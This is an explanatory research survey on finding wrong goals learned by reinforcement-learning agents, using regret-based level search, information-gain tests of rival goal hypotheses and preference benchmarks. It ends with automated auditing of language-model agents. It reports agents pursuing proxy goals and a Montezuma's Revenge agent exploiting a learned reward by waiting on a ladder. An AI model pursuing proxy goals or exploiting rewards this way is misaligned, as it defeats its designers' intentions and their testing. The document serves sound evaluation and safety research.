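The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every level. That policy has zero regret, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. The argument doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers all proxy goals, including those nobody has thought of.

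The same tolerance is much stricter when applied to regret in each maze than to average loss. The corner-seeking mouse in the example loses 0.01 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.02, but its regret is close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, whatever method produced it.

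The last step of the proof applies to a finished agent without the earlier steps. If the agent's largest regret on any level in the space is r, its average regret on any mixture of those levels is at most r. An exact search that found no regret above r would therefore rule out any proxy goal that causes more regret than that within the space. Real searches are inexact. If the search may miss the true maximum by up to η, the bound rises to r + η, and a tester usually does not know η.

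#### When the agent cannot see everything

If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some regret, as in the T-maze of Beukman and colleagues. The guarantee then weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the deployment levels.

Suppose the level space includes T-mazes with a hidden goal, where a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. If deployment contains only fully visible cheese mazes, where zero regret is possible, g is 0.5. A mouse could then run to the corner instead of the cheese half the time in every maze and still satisfy the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues as the remedy.

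### Three tasks and two estimates of regret

The experiments used three small grid worlds modeled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. In each, one program generated mostly non-distinguishing levels and another generated mostly distinguishing ones. The researchers mixed the two, varying the second program's share from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

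- **Cheese in the Corner** is the maze already described, on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, each of which is a wall with a probability of 25%.
- **Cheese on a Dish** has the cheese and a dish on the same square in training and on separate squares in the test. The proxy goal is to reach the dish, and touching either object ends the episode.
- **Keys and Chests** gives a reward of 1 for each chest opened, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal also rewards collecting keys, so an agent that pursues it makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

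The researchers compared domain randomization, which draws levels from the mixture, with robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL. The two regret-based methods drew new levels from the same mixture and kept the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also made copies of stored levels with 12 small changes each. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but they never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so they almost never changed whether a level was distinguishing.

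Both methods estimated regret as the best return in the level minus the agent's current average return. One estimate used the highest return any version of the agent had achieved there, much like Maximum Monte Carlo. If the mouse once reached the cheese by chance and scored 1 but now averages 0.1, the estimate is 0.9.

The other estimate used the exact best return. In the mazes, this is γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest route to the cheese. With the training value of γ, 0.999, a 20-step route is worth 0.98. In Keys and Chests, the program found the best return by trying all 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests. Exact calculation is possible only in simple environments, and the researchers used it as a stand-in for better estimators than currently exist.

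### How rare the separating levels could be

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal in the test unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The published settings imply that a run in Cheese in the Corner used roughly 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of them had the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse still learned to seek the corner.

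In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training mixture, and some did so at lower shares. Using an adversary had the same effect as raising the share tenfold under domain randomization. In all three tasks, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than these levels appeared in the mixture, apart from one failure in Keys and Chests. The adversaries still chose them less often as they became rarer in the mixture, and every method except the strongest failed below a certain share.

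ACCEL with the exact best return was the strongest combination and was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, a run in Cheese in the Corner would draw only about 16 mazes with the cheese outside the corner. ACCEL kept these mazes as long as the mouse did badly in them, and filled its list with altered copies. Robust prioritized level replay with the estimate based on past returns was the least robust, since it could replay a rare maze but not make more like it.

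Two checks support the conclusion that the agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal. Agents that did badly in the test levels did well in levels like those they had trained on, and they scored highly in the test levels by the proxy reward, which the researchers had never used in training.

All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods also ran the agent in new levels to estimate regret, which roughly tripled their total simulator steps. To check whether this explained the difference in results, the researchers trained domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. At a share of 0.1%, it gradually learned the intended goal. At lower shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps, so the extra simulation does not explain the whole difference.

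The threshold for each task also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is. The agent's input was a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and six identical ones for the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to produce a clearer failure. With a single dish grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing levels, and each additional copy made it more likely to fail. The extra copies affected the regret-based methods much less, and their adversaries raised the share of distinguishing levels by about the same amount however many copies there were.

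Agents sometimes failed even where the average score was high. The researchers put the cheese on each of 122 squares in one maze in turn. Better methods and higher shares produced agents that reached the cheese on more of these squares, but some agents still failed on isolated squares. A tester who moved the cheese to two or three places by hand could easily miss these failures.

#### The same search with low return as the score

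Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reran the experiment with an adversary that sought low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, for most mixtures, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of the mazes the generator produced with the cheese in the corner. The agents then learned little in any kind of level, because they seldom received a reward. The researchers prove that an agent can satisfy this objective perfectly and still misgeneralize. If the level space contains levels where no policy earns anything, an agent that earns nothing elsewhere has the same worst-case return as a perfect one.

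### The failure in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from past returns. A test level has few chests, so the agent is unlikely to open them all by chance, and its highest return on that level stays low. The estimate uses this low value as the best possible return.

Suppose that in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent opens one chest, spends the rest of the episode gathering keys, and has never done better. The estimated regret is 0, but the true regret is about 2 because a good policy would open all three chests. Suppose that in another level, with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent opens two chests on average and has once opened three. The estimated regret is 1, which is correct. The search keeps the second level and discards the first, although training on the first would have corrected the agent.

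The problem was worse in ACCEL than in prioritized level replay because ACCEL also copies levels, and it copied the wrong ones. ACCEL succeeded in the same task when it used the exact best return, so the failure came from the estimate of that return.

Later work suggests two other ways to estimate regret. The one by Mead and colleagues did well in mazes with a locked door and a key, which have a similar structure. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called FARR, which trains a new policy for each level whose regret it estimates. This takes a lot of compute during training, when a program must score millions of levels, but a tester with a finished agent could use it only on a shortlist of levels. A policy trained only on a level with 10 keys and 3 chests would have a good chance of learning to open all three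 chests.

### Levels that training never contained

When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's changes could not create any, every method failed. In another version of ACCEL, the last of the 12 changes moved the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, chose at random between many keys with few chests and few keys with many chests. With either estimate of regret, this version filled its list with distinguishing levels even when the mixture contained none, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization.

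A more restricted version of the search moved the cheese to a random square only as often as the mixture did and otherwise put it back in the corner. It did worse than the main version, which left the cheese where it was. If the mixture put the cheese on a random square in 1% of mazes, about 99 in 100 copies of a rare maze would have the cheese back in the corner, so the search could not build on what it had found.

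The success at zero shows that a search can reveal a wrong goal that the training levels could not. However, the researchers chose which changes to allow, and they included the one that mattered. Moving the cheese is an obvious change to try in a maze. Switching between many keys and few nearly specifies the proxy goal in advance, because the researchers designed the test on the assumption that the agent might overvalue keys.

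### The two assumptions

One of the two assumptions Abdel Sadek and colleagues state is that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the search has identified them, so the level space must contain some. They suggest that simulators and learned world models could supply very wide level spaces. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

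The second assumption is that the reward function is correct in distinguishing levels, the rare cases that designers are least likely to have considered. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a learned reward can go wrong in this way. In an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. The learned reward gave credit for states from which success was likely, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, collecting reward. Waiting on the ladder would produce little or no regret under that reward.

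In Keys and Chests, a learned reward might give credit for picking up keys because keys usually lead to chests. The search would then find high regret in an agent that went straight to the chests and low regret in one that hoarded keys, and training on those levels would teach the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave it to future work to treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

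The experiment was an easy test of search in one respect, because random sampling with a good score would be enough to expose the corner-seeking mouse. Suppose a tester has a finished agent, can compute the best return exactly, and draws mazes at random from a generator that puts the cheese away from the corner once in 100,000 mazes. On average, the tester would find the first such maze after 100,000 episodes of at most 128 steps, or about 6% of the steps used in training. The adversary matters more for training, where the agent needs to meet these levels repeatedly, and for larger level spaces, where nobody can compute the best return and the revealing levels may be far rarer.

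Regret is also harder to estimate for an agent that has finished training. Estimating it from past returns worked in the two cheese tasks because a learning agent sometimes reached the cheese by luck, which a frozen corner-seeking mouse does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could also tell a wrong goal from a missing skill only because they already had a proxy goal to measure. A researcher who does not know the proxy needs a way to compare several candidate goals.

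### Later work on regret and wrong goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, list this work among studies that measure an agent only against the best possible return. They argue that such a measure cannot separate an agent that helps less than it could from one that does harm. They propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value V∅ is the return if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value V⊥ is the return from a course of events unrelated to what people want. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

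V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the example grid, people's own activity would secure a value V∅ of about 7.8, and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that earns 3.9 loses about half of what people would have secured without it.

A regret search can rank a level where the agent helped above one where it did damage. Suppose the best possible return in one level is 10, the agent earns 2, and the return without the agent is 0. In another level the best return is 1, the agent earns −4, and the return without it is again 0. The regret is 8 in the first level and 5 in the second, so the search ranks the first higher. A tester concerned about harm could instead rank levels by how far the agent's return falls below the return without it. That score would miss the corner-seeking mouse, because the cheese goes uneaten whether or not the mouse is there.

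Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) returned to Cheese in the Corner in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* to study why training settles on the wrong goal. They removed the inner walls, leaving an open room of 11 by 11 squares, and calculated regret exactly. They put the cheese on a random square in 40% to 70% of the levels, far above the 10% that domain randomization had needed.

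Many agents went through a corner-seeking stage during training. They first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. They then ran toward the corner and ate the cheese only if it lay on a shortest route there. Finally, they went straight to the cheese. Agents stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time, then changed abruptly. Stopping training during the second stage would have left an agent with the wrong goal. In some settings, agents skipped that stage.

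Elliott and colleagues explain the order by a tradeoff between regret and complexity. They estimated the complexity of a policy from how quickly regret rises when the network's weights change slightly. In 25 runs with one setting, the average estimate was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealized Bayesian learner, they prove that a simpler policy with higher regret can be preferable until the number of episodes n is large enough that

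n / log n > (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

When the difference in complexity is about 200, as between the last two stages, the learner switches away from the corner-seeking policy after about 20,000 episodes if that policy's average regret is higher by 0.1. If it is higher by only 0.01, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. The policy's average regret is roughly proportional to the share of distinguishing levels, so the rarer those levels are, the longer the simple policy should last. This gives a reason to expect what the first theorem shows only to be possible. The episode counts only illustrate the formula, because nobody has worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to the gradient methods that train real networks.

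Brown and Young approach the same question through prediction. They compared agents from more than 100 training procedures, many with several stages, to see whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behavior in new environments. A tester could use such predictions to start the search in levels that would reveal the most likely proxies.

Given the stages that Elliott and colleagues found, an earlier version of the mouse would probably have sought the corner too. Earlier versions of the agent, which supplied most of MADRID's reference policies, would therefore be a poor choice of reference policy here.

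## Searching for disagreement between rival goals in a trained agent, 2026

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could confirm that their agents had learned the wrong goal because they had written down the proxy reward in advance. A tester who receives a finished agent usually has several suspected goals instead. The tester can adapt methods for telling reward functions apart by writing down every suspected goal, predicting what the agent would do under each, and searching for a level where the predictions differ most. Those methods chose situations for human experts and designers. For a trained agent, the same calculation can pick a different level than a search for failures or regret would.

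### Scoring a level by what one run would reveal

The search repeats five steps:

1. List the goal hypotheses R₁, R₂ and so on, including the intended goal, and give each a probability pᵢ.
2. Decide what to record about a run, such as whether the mouse reaches the cheese first, the corner first, or neither.
3. For each candidate level θ, work out the probability of every outcome o under every hypothesis, P(o | Rᵢ, θ).
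4. Score the level, then alter the best levels and score the new versions.
5. Run the agent in the winning level, update the probabilities and start again.

The score is the information gain, applied to the recorded outcome:

D(θ) = H[Σᵢ pᵢ P(o | Rᵢ, θ)] − Σᵢ pᵢ H[P(o | Rᵢ, θ)]

The disagreement score is zero if every goal on the list leads to the same outcomes, and highest if each goal reliably leads to a different outcome. In a small maze, a shortest-path program can supply the predictions in step 3. In other environments, the tester needs a policy for each goal on the list, trained on varied levels in the same way as a reference policy for regret.

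The agent doesn't run until step 5, so a lucky or unlucky run cannot affect which level is chosen. This avoids the selection bias that affects MADRID's archive.

Suppose a mouse seeks the corner, but the tester thinks its goal is equally likely to be the cheese or the corner. The mouse goes to its goal in 90% of runs. In the other 10% it goes to the other place, or nowhere in particular if the cheese is in the corner. In a hard maze it gets lost in 80% of runs, and the 90/10 split applies to the rest. Reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the example ignores discounting.

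| Maze | Failure rate | Regret | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, easy maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Cheese elsewhere, hard maze | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Cheese and corner both walled off | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A search for failures picks the last maze, where no mouse could succeed. A search for regret picks the hard maze, where the mouse reaches the cheese in only 2% of runs although a perfect mouse always would. The information score is highest for the easy maze. Most of the regret in the hard maze comes from the mouse getting lost, which would happen with either goal, so the tester would need about five times as many runs there to learn as much as in the easy maze.

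The hard maze illustrates a general rule. If the agent reaches one of the candidate goals in a share c of runs, and c is the same under every hypothesis, then the score is c multiplied by the information from a run that reaches a goal. A lower c therefore lowers the score, so the tester doesn't need to check separately whether success was possible. A tester could estimate c from the agent's runs in similar levels, much as Uesato and colleagues predicted falls and crashes. The rule fails if one goal is harder to reach than the other. If the corner is close and the cheese is behind many walls, a mouse that reaches neither was more likely looking for the cheese. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the tester has modeled the mouse's skill.

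A level's score also falls as evidence comes in. After one run to the corner in the easy maze, the probability of the corner goal rises from 50% to 90%, and the maze's score falls to 0.21 bits. After a second run to the corner, the probability is 99% and the score is 0.03 bits. The search then moves on to levels that distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. Regret, by contrast, stays at 0.9 no matter how often the mouse runs.

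### Two wrong goals with the same regret

The regret of a level depends only on the agent's behavior and the intended reward. If two wrong goals lead to the same run in a level, the agent's regret there is the same whichever goal it has. The regret may also be the same when the runs differ.

In CoinRun, for example, Langosco and colleagues had to decide whether their agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Suppose a tester considers three goals equally likely (reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right), and the agent always follows its goal, which is in fact to move right.

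| Level | Regret | Information at first (bits) | Information after the agent has run past a coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere, solid end wall | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere, end wall the agent can walk through | 1 | 1.58 | 1 |

The last two levels have the same regret, because an agent with either wrong goal leaves the coin behind. Only the level with the passable wall separates the two wrong goals, but searching by regret gives no reason to choose it over the other. If the tester removed the coin from that level, the regret would be zero for every policy, but a run would still show whether the agent stopped at the wall.

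This matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere, because an agent that seeks walls and one that moves right will behave differently in any level whose walls are in unusual places. It matters little if the tester only has to decide whether to release the agent, since either wrong goal is a reason not to.

A tester could also measure the agent's regret under every goal on the list. High regret under a goal, in a level where the agent has the skill to achieve it, is evidence that the agent isn't pursuing that goal. Low regret is weaker evidence that it is, because a reward function that gives the same reward for everything produces zero regret for any agent, so regret could never rule it out. The information score avoids this problem because such a reward function makes every outcome about equally likely, so it loses probability to any goal that predicts the runs better.

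### Searching two systems at once

Aviation engineers had already built a search for situations where two systems behave differently. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues compared a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. They looked for encounters in which ACAS X allowed a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and TCAS did not.

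Their method runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system. Both copies use the same random seed, so the pilots and aircraft do the same things in both until the two systems give different advice. A tree search chooses the seeds and receives a reward made up of these parts:

- a bonus if the ACAS X run ends in a near-collision, and otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft
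- a penalty of the same size as the bonus if the TCAS run ends in a near-collision, and otherwise a bonus equal to the closest distance
- the log probability of each step in both runs, so that the search prefers likely events

Lee and colleagues could have stress-tested ACAS X alone and replayed the failures on TCAS, but the search would then have focused on encounters where both systems fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. The search covered 2,700 starting arrangements, each of which took three hours on one processor, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained near-collisions, from ten starting arrangements. The reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS failed, found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting arrangements. The difference agrees with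 large simulation studies in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, although counts from a search for failures do not measure how often failures occur.

The comparison also exposed a tradeoff in the design of ACAS X. It alerts pilots late to avoid unnecessary warnings, which Lee and colleagues note can hurt when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. ACAS X then strengthened its original advice, which now brought them closer together. TCAS gave no advice, and the aircraft passed safely.

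The same method could distinguish between goals if a corner-seeking policy replaced ACAS X and a cheese-seeking policy replaced TCAS. The search would look for mazes where the corner-seeker misses the cheese and the cheese-seeker reaches it. Sealed or badly tangled mazes would score poorly because both policies would fail. The tester would then run the agent in the mazes that remain. The shared seed would again rule out random differences at the start as the cause of a difference between the runs.

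However, the reward compares only whether each system failed. It amounts to regret against a single reference policy, with a term for likelihood. A search comparing a wall-seeking policy with one that moves right would find no difference, because both miss the coin. To distinguish them, the reward would have to compare where the two runs end.

#### Differences of ability and differences of preference

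Two agents can also behave differently because one is less skilled. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to identify the disagreements that come from different preferences. They built on *I Don't Think So* (2021), which found that people were better at picking the stronger of two agents after seeing summaries of situations where the agents disagree.

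The method of Gajcin and colleagues runs policy A and checks at every step whether policy B would have acted differently. At each disagreement, it runs both policies separately for a fixed number of steps, records where each ends up, and then returns control to A. A disagreement counts as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

- on average, the two policies are confident in their choice of action, with a score above a threshold of at least 0.8
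- the policies value the state where they disagree about equally, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1
- each policy values its own end state about as much as the other values its own, again within 0.1

If the cheese in an open maze were moved, a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse would both expect to succeed. Each would end up satisfied in a different place, so the method would record a difference in preference. If one mouse got lost, it would value its end state less, and the method would exclude the disagreement.

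The confidence score depends on the units of the reward. It applies a softmax to the values of the available actions, which turns them into shares that sum to 1, and takes the largest share. In the driving task that Gajcin and colleagues used, the car has five actions and a successful merge earns 1,000. If the best action is worth 5 points more than each of the others, its share is already 0.97, even though the gap is only half a percent of the merge reward. The condition would exclude almost nothing unless the tester rescaled the values first.

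The method also needs the value estimates of both policies, and it covers only states that A reaches in ordinary runs. In the mouse's training mazes, the two goals never require different actions, so there would be no disagreements to classify. Searching over levels would produce disagreements, which the three conditions could then filter.

### Goals missing from the list

A level scores zero if it separates only goals that nobody has listed, even if it would reveal a lot about the agent. A level can also score close to zero when the tester is nearly certain of one listed goal. If the tester starts out 99% sure that the mouse wants the cheese, the easy maze scores 0.025 bits instead of 0.53, and the search may use its runs on a minor question.

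Another option is to give every candidate goal the same probability when choosing levels, which keeps an unlikely goal from dropping out of the search before anyone has tested it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that makes a similar assumption, roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. This is doubtful as a prediction about real networks. Elliott and colleagues found that simple policies tend to come first, and Brown and Young found that networks learn to value some features more readily than others. The tester can use more realistic probabilities when drawing conclusions from the runs.

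#### Noticing that a goal is missing

Suppose the mouse goes to whichever is closer, the cheese or the corner, but the tester has listed only "cheese" and "corner" as possible goals. In 20 easy mazes, the mouse goes to the cheese 12 times and to the corner 8 times. If the tester assumes that the mouse follows its goal 90% of the time, the four extra runs to the cheese give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of "cheese".

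The confidence is misplaced. If a mouse wanted the cheese and followed its goal 90% of the time, it would miss the cheese eight or more times in only about one of every 2,400 tests of 20 runs. Comparing the hypotheses only with one another doesn't show this poor fit, so the tester also has to check how well the best one predicts the runs.

One way to build in this check is to add a catch-all hypothesis that gives the cheese and the corner equal chances in every maze. Even if it starts at a probability of 1%, with the rest split evenly between the two goals, these 20 runs raise it to 87%. The catch-all doesn't identify the missing goal, but the mazes with unexpected results are a good place to look for it. Here, the cheese would be farther away than the corner in all eight mazes where the mouse ignored the cheese, which would suggest adding "whichever is closer" to the list. Mini and colleagues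 found that distances predicted much of their maze network's behavior.

#### Learning candidate goals from the training data

A program can also propose candidate environments. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent had hardly sought the coin.

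Their method, called ACE, then collected images from 50 levels with the coin moved, without any information about reward in those levels. It used the images and what had and had not earned reward in training to produce two reward functions that agreed on the training levels and differed on the new ones. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at one picture typical of each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function and got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two reward functions, without anyone choosing, got it in 65.4%.

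Armstrong and colleagues were looking for the reward the designers intended, but the same pair of functions would also give a tester a good list of candidate goals, because both fit the training rewards and an agent could have learned either one. The main weakness is that ACE needed images from levels where the coin had moved, so someone had already thought of moving it, or at least had a generator that did. With only two functions, ACE also could not have distinguished the goal of reaching the end wall from the goal of moving right. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it keeps the functions different. However, Armstrong and colleagues describe a published method for classifiers, which trains one network with several outputs and penalizes the outputs for agreeing on unlabeled data.

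Candidate goals can also come from the agent itself, if people can read its policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests. In its example, an agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. A reader can see which observations such a tree uses and form a goal hypothesis from them. The researchers still supplied the test levels, which had the goal and the lava in random places, rather than finding them through a search.

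Longer lists do not help when no available environment can separate two goals, such as answering honestly and giving the answers evaluators would accept. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyze this pair in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

### Likely levels and separating levels

Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely failure. They estimated probabilities mainly from radar records of real air traffic, so a likely failure was one that pilots might actually meet. For a tester who has no such records and wants to find wrong goals, the distribution of training levels is close to the worst possible substitute.

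If an agent finishes training with an average regret of ε over the training levels, the levels where its regret is at least r can make up at most a share ε/r of training, because a larger share would push the average above ε. With ε = 0.02 and r = 0.9, that is about 2%. Training would have removed a wrong goal that caused high regret in common levels, so any wrong goal that remains causes high regret only in levels that were rare in training or absent from it.

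Even a small preference for likely levels can therefore make a search miss the evidence. Suppose a search adds λ times the natural logarithm of a level's training probability to its information score, and compares two mazes with the same walls, one with the cheese in the corner and one with it elsewhere. If the generator moved the cheese out of the corner once in 100,000 mazes, the second maze's log probability is at least 11.5 lower. Its information score is only 0.53 higher, so its total is lower whenever λ is above 0.046.

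In the aviation search, the bonus for a near-collision outweighs the likelihood terms, which mostly serve to rank the failures. A tester could likewise first require that a level separate the rival goals, then choose the likeliest level that does. The search could still reveal the mouse's wrong goal, but it would favor levels that differ least from training. If the cheese was always within two squares of the corner in training, the search would tend to put it three squares away, where a corner-seeking mouse may well eat it on the way to the corner.

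#### What could replace likelihood

A plausibility requirement is meant to exclude levels whose results mean nothing. A better requirement for a test of goals is that the agent could have done the right thing in the level and that people agree on what the right thing was. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that books restaurant tables and whose training included no pandemic. A pandemic is still a fair test, because the assistant could arrange a video call and most users would want it to.

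A tester can use a matched pair of mazes to check whether a mouse's failure comes from its goal rather than a lack of ability. The tester starts with a maze that the mouse reliably solves when the cheese is in the corner, then moves only the cheese. The walls are still typical of training, and the mouse has already shown that it can navigate them. A program can confirm that a route to the cheese exists. If the mouse now runs skilfully to the empty corner, neither the difficulty of the maze nor unfamiliar walls can explain the result. The tester has kept the training distribution for the walls and replaced the distribution for the cheese with a uniform one. The hard maze fails this check because the mouse gets lost there even with the cheese in the corner.

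A drawback of the matched pair is that someone must decide which feature to change. A search can change each feature in turn, but it may miss a proxy that depends on a combination of them. Moving the cheese may also make it harder to see, which would require a further check, such as a run in which the cheese is the only thing worth reaching near the new spot.

A search for levels that reveal an agent's goal can include levels that could not occur in the ordinary game, as long as the agent stays competent in them. The clearest evidence about what the CoinRun agent was doing came from letting it walk through the end wall, which is impossible in the ordinary game.

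Likelihood is useful afterwards for deciding which of the agent's wrong goals to fix first, and the estimates should then reflect the environments where people will use the agent. Such estimates can be wrong too. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved an aircraft suddenly climbing or descending toward another as they were about to pass. They judged these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive. For another near-collision, they could not say how, or whether, the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. Errors about starting positions would matter more in a maze test, where the starting arrangement is the whole level.

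### A benchmark with known answers

No published study appears to have taken an agent trained by reinforcement learning, listed its possible goals, and searched for levels where those goals call for different behavior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested its version of the search on synthetic grid worlds with simulated demonstrations and describes the work as preliminary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied adversaries that maximize diversity or learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

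A May 2026 study by Brown and Young is the closest work, although it involves no search. It measures the preferences of 298 trained agents completely enough that other researchers could use the results to check a search's answers. The agents trained for 3 million steps per stage to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Some then trained on a second object, and 190 of the 298 had a distractor object in their mazes that gave no reward. An agent trained on red crosses might have learned to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses. A maze with a red ring and a blue cross would show whether it favors color or shape.

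Testing all 276 pairs of objects took 27,600 runs for each agent and about 8.2 million in all. Brown and Young also recorded how often the agent reached neither object within 200 steps.

They then gave every object a score for each agent, on the scale used for chess ratings. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the scores, so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs named the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest, leaving out pairs where the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other. An agent's preferences therefore mostly form a consistent ranking, although training had never required it to choose between most of these objects.

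An adaptive search could exploit a consistent ranking to test fewer pairs. Ranking 24 objects takes at least about 79 yes-or-no answers, since there are 24! possible orders and log₂ 24! is about 79. The full test used 276 pairs, so even a perfect search with a reliable answer from each pair could cut the number of pairs only by a factor of about 3.5. Further savings would have to come from running fewer than 100 mazes on pairs where the preference is obvious.

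A researcher could measure the saving without training anything, because the code and data are public. The search would pick a pair of objects, a program would draw an outcome at random using the frequencies recorded for that agent, and the search would update its estimates and pick again. The researcher would count the runs needed before the search's ranking matches the one from all 27,600, and compare that with picking pairs at random. This would also test whether the search wastes runs on ties. An agent with no preference between two objects will reach each about half the time, so the outcome of each run stays unpredictable, but after enough runs, more of them add almost no information.

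#### Starting from the training history

Brown and Young's model for predicting preferences from an agent's training could provide the starting probabilities. It represents the agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes, and simulates how each stage of training would shift them. All 298 agents share the model's 57 adjustable parameters. The model correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3% of cases with those runs included.

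In the version without memory, which had the weaker result, features that earned reward in the first stage stayed attractive after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. An agent trained on crosses and then on rings may still go to crosses, so a list of goals should include those of earlier training stages as well as the latest one. When both stages rewarded the same feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about whatever was new.

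Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The tester can vary only the objects, and there are few enough pairs to test every one. A good result on this benchmark would show that an adaptive search reduces the number of runs needed, but not that it can find a rare revealing level among 10^50 possible mazes. A harder version would also let the search choose the walls and the objects' positions, but then there would be no complete set of results to compare it with.

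## Generated test scenarios for language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

Brown and Young could test every pair of their 24 objects, but nobody can list every situation a language-model agent might meet, because it reads and writes text and uses tools such as a command line, an email account or a company's files. A level for such an agent is a written scenario consisting of its instructions, the files it can open, the tools it can call, and the replies of the people it works for. Language models can write all of this, as they already did for driving scenes, so researchers now use them to propose the levels and score the results.

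### One model tests another

In October 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri, which tests a model in simulated conversations. A researcher starts with a seed, which here means a short written description of a situation to try. The loop then has four steps:

1. An auditor model invents a user and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives to a model.
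2. The target model responds. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of every tool the target calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for a fixed list of behaviors, such as deceiving the user.
4. Researchers read the transcripts and revise the seeds.

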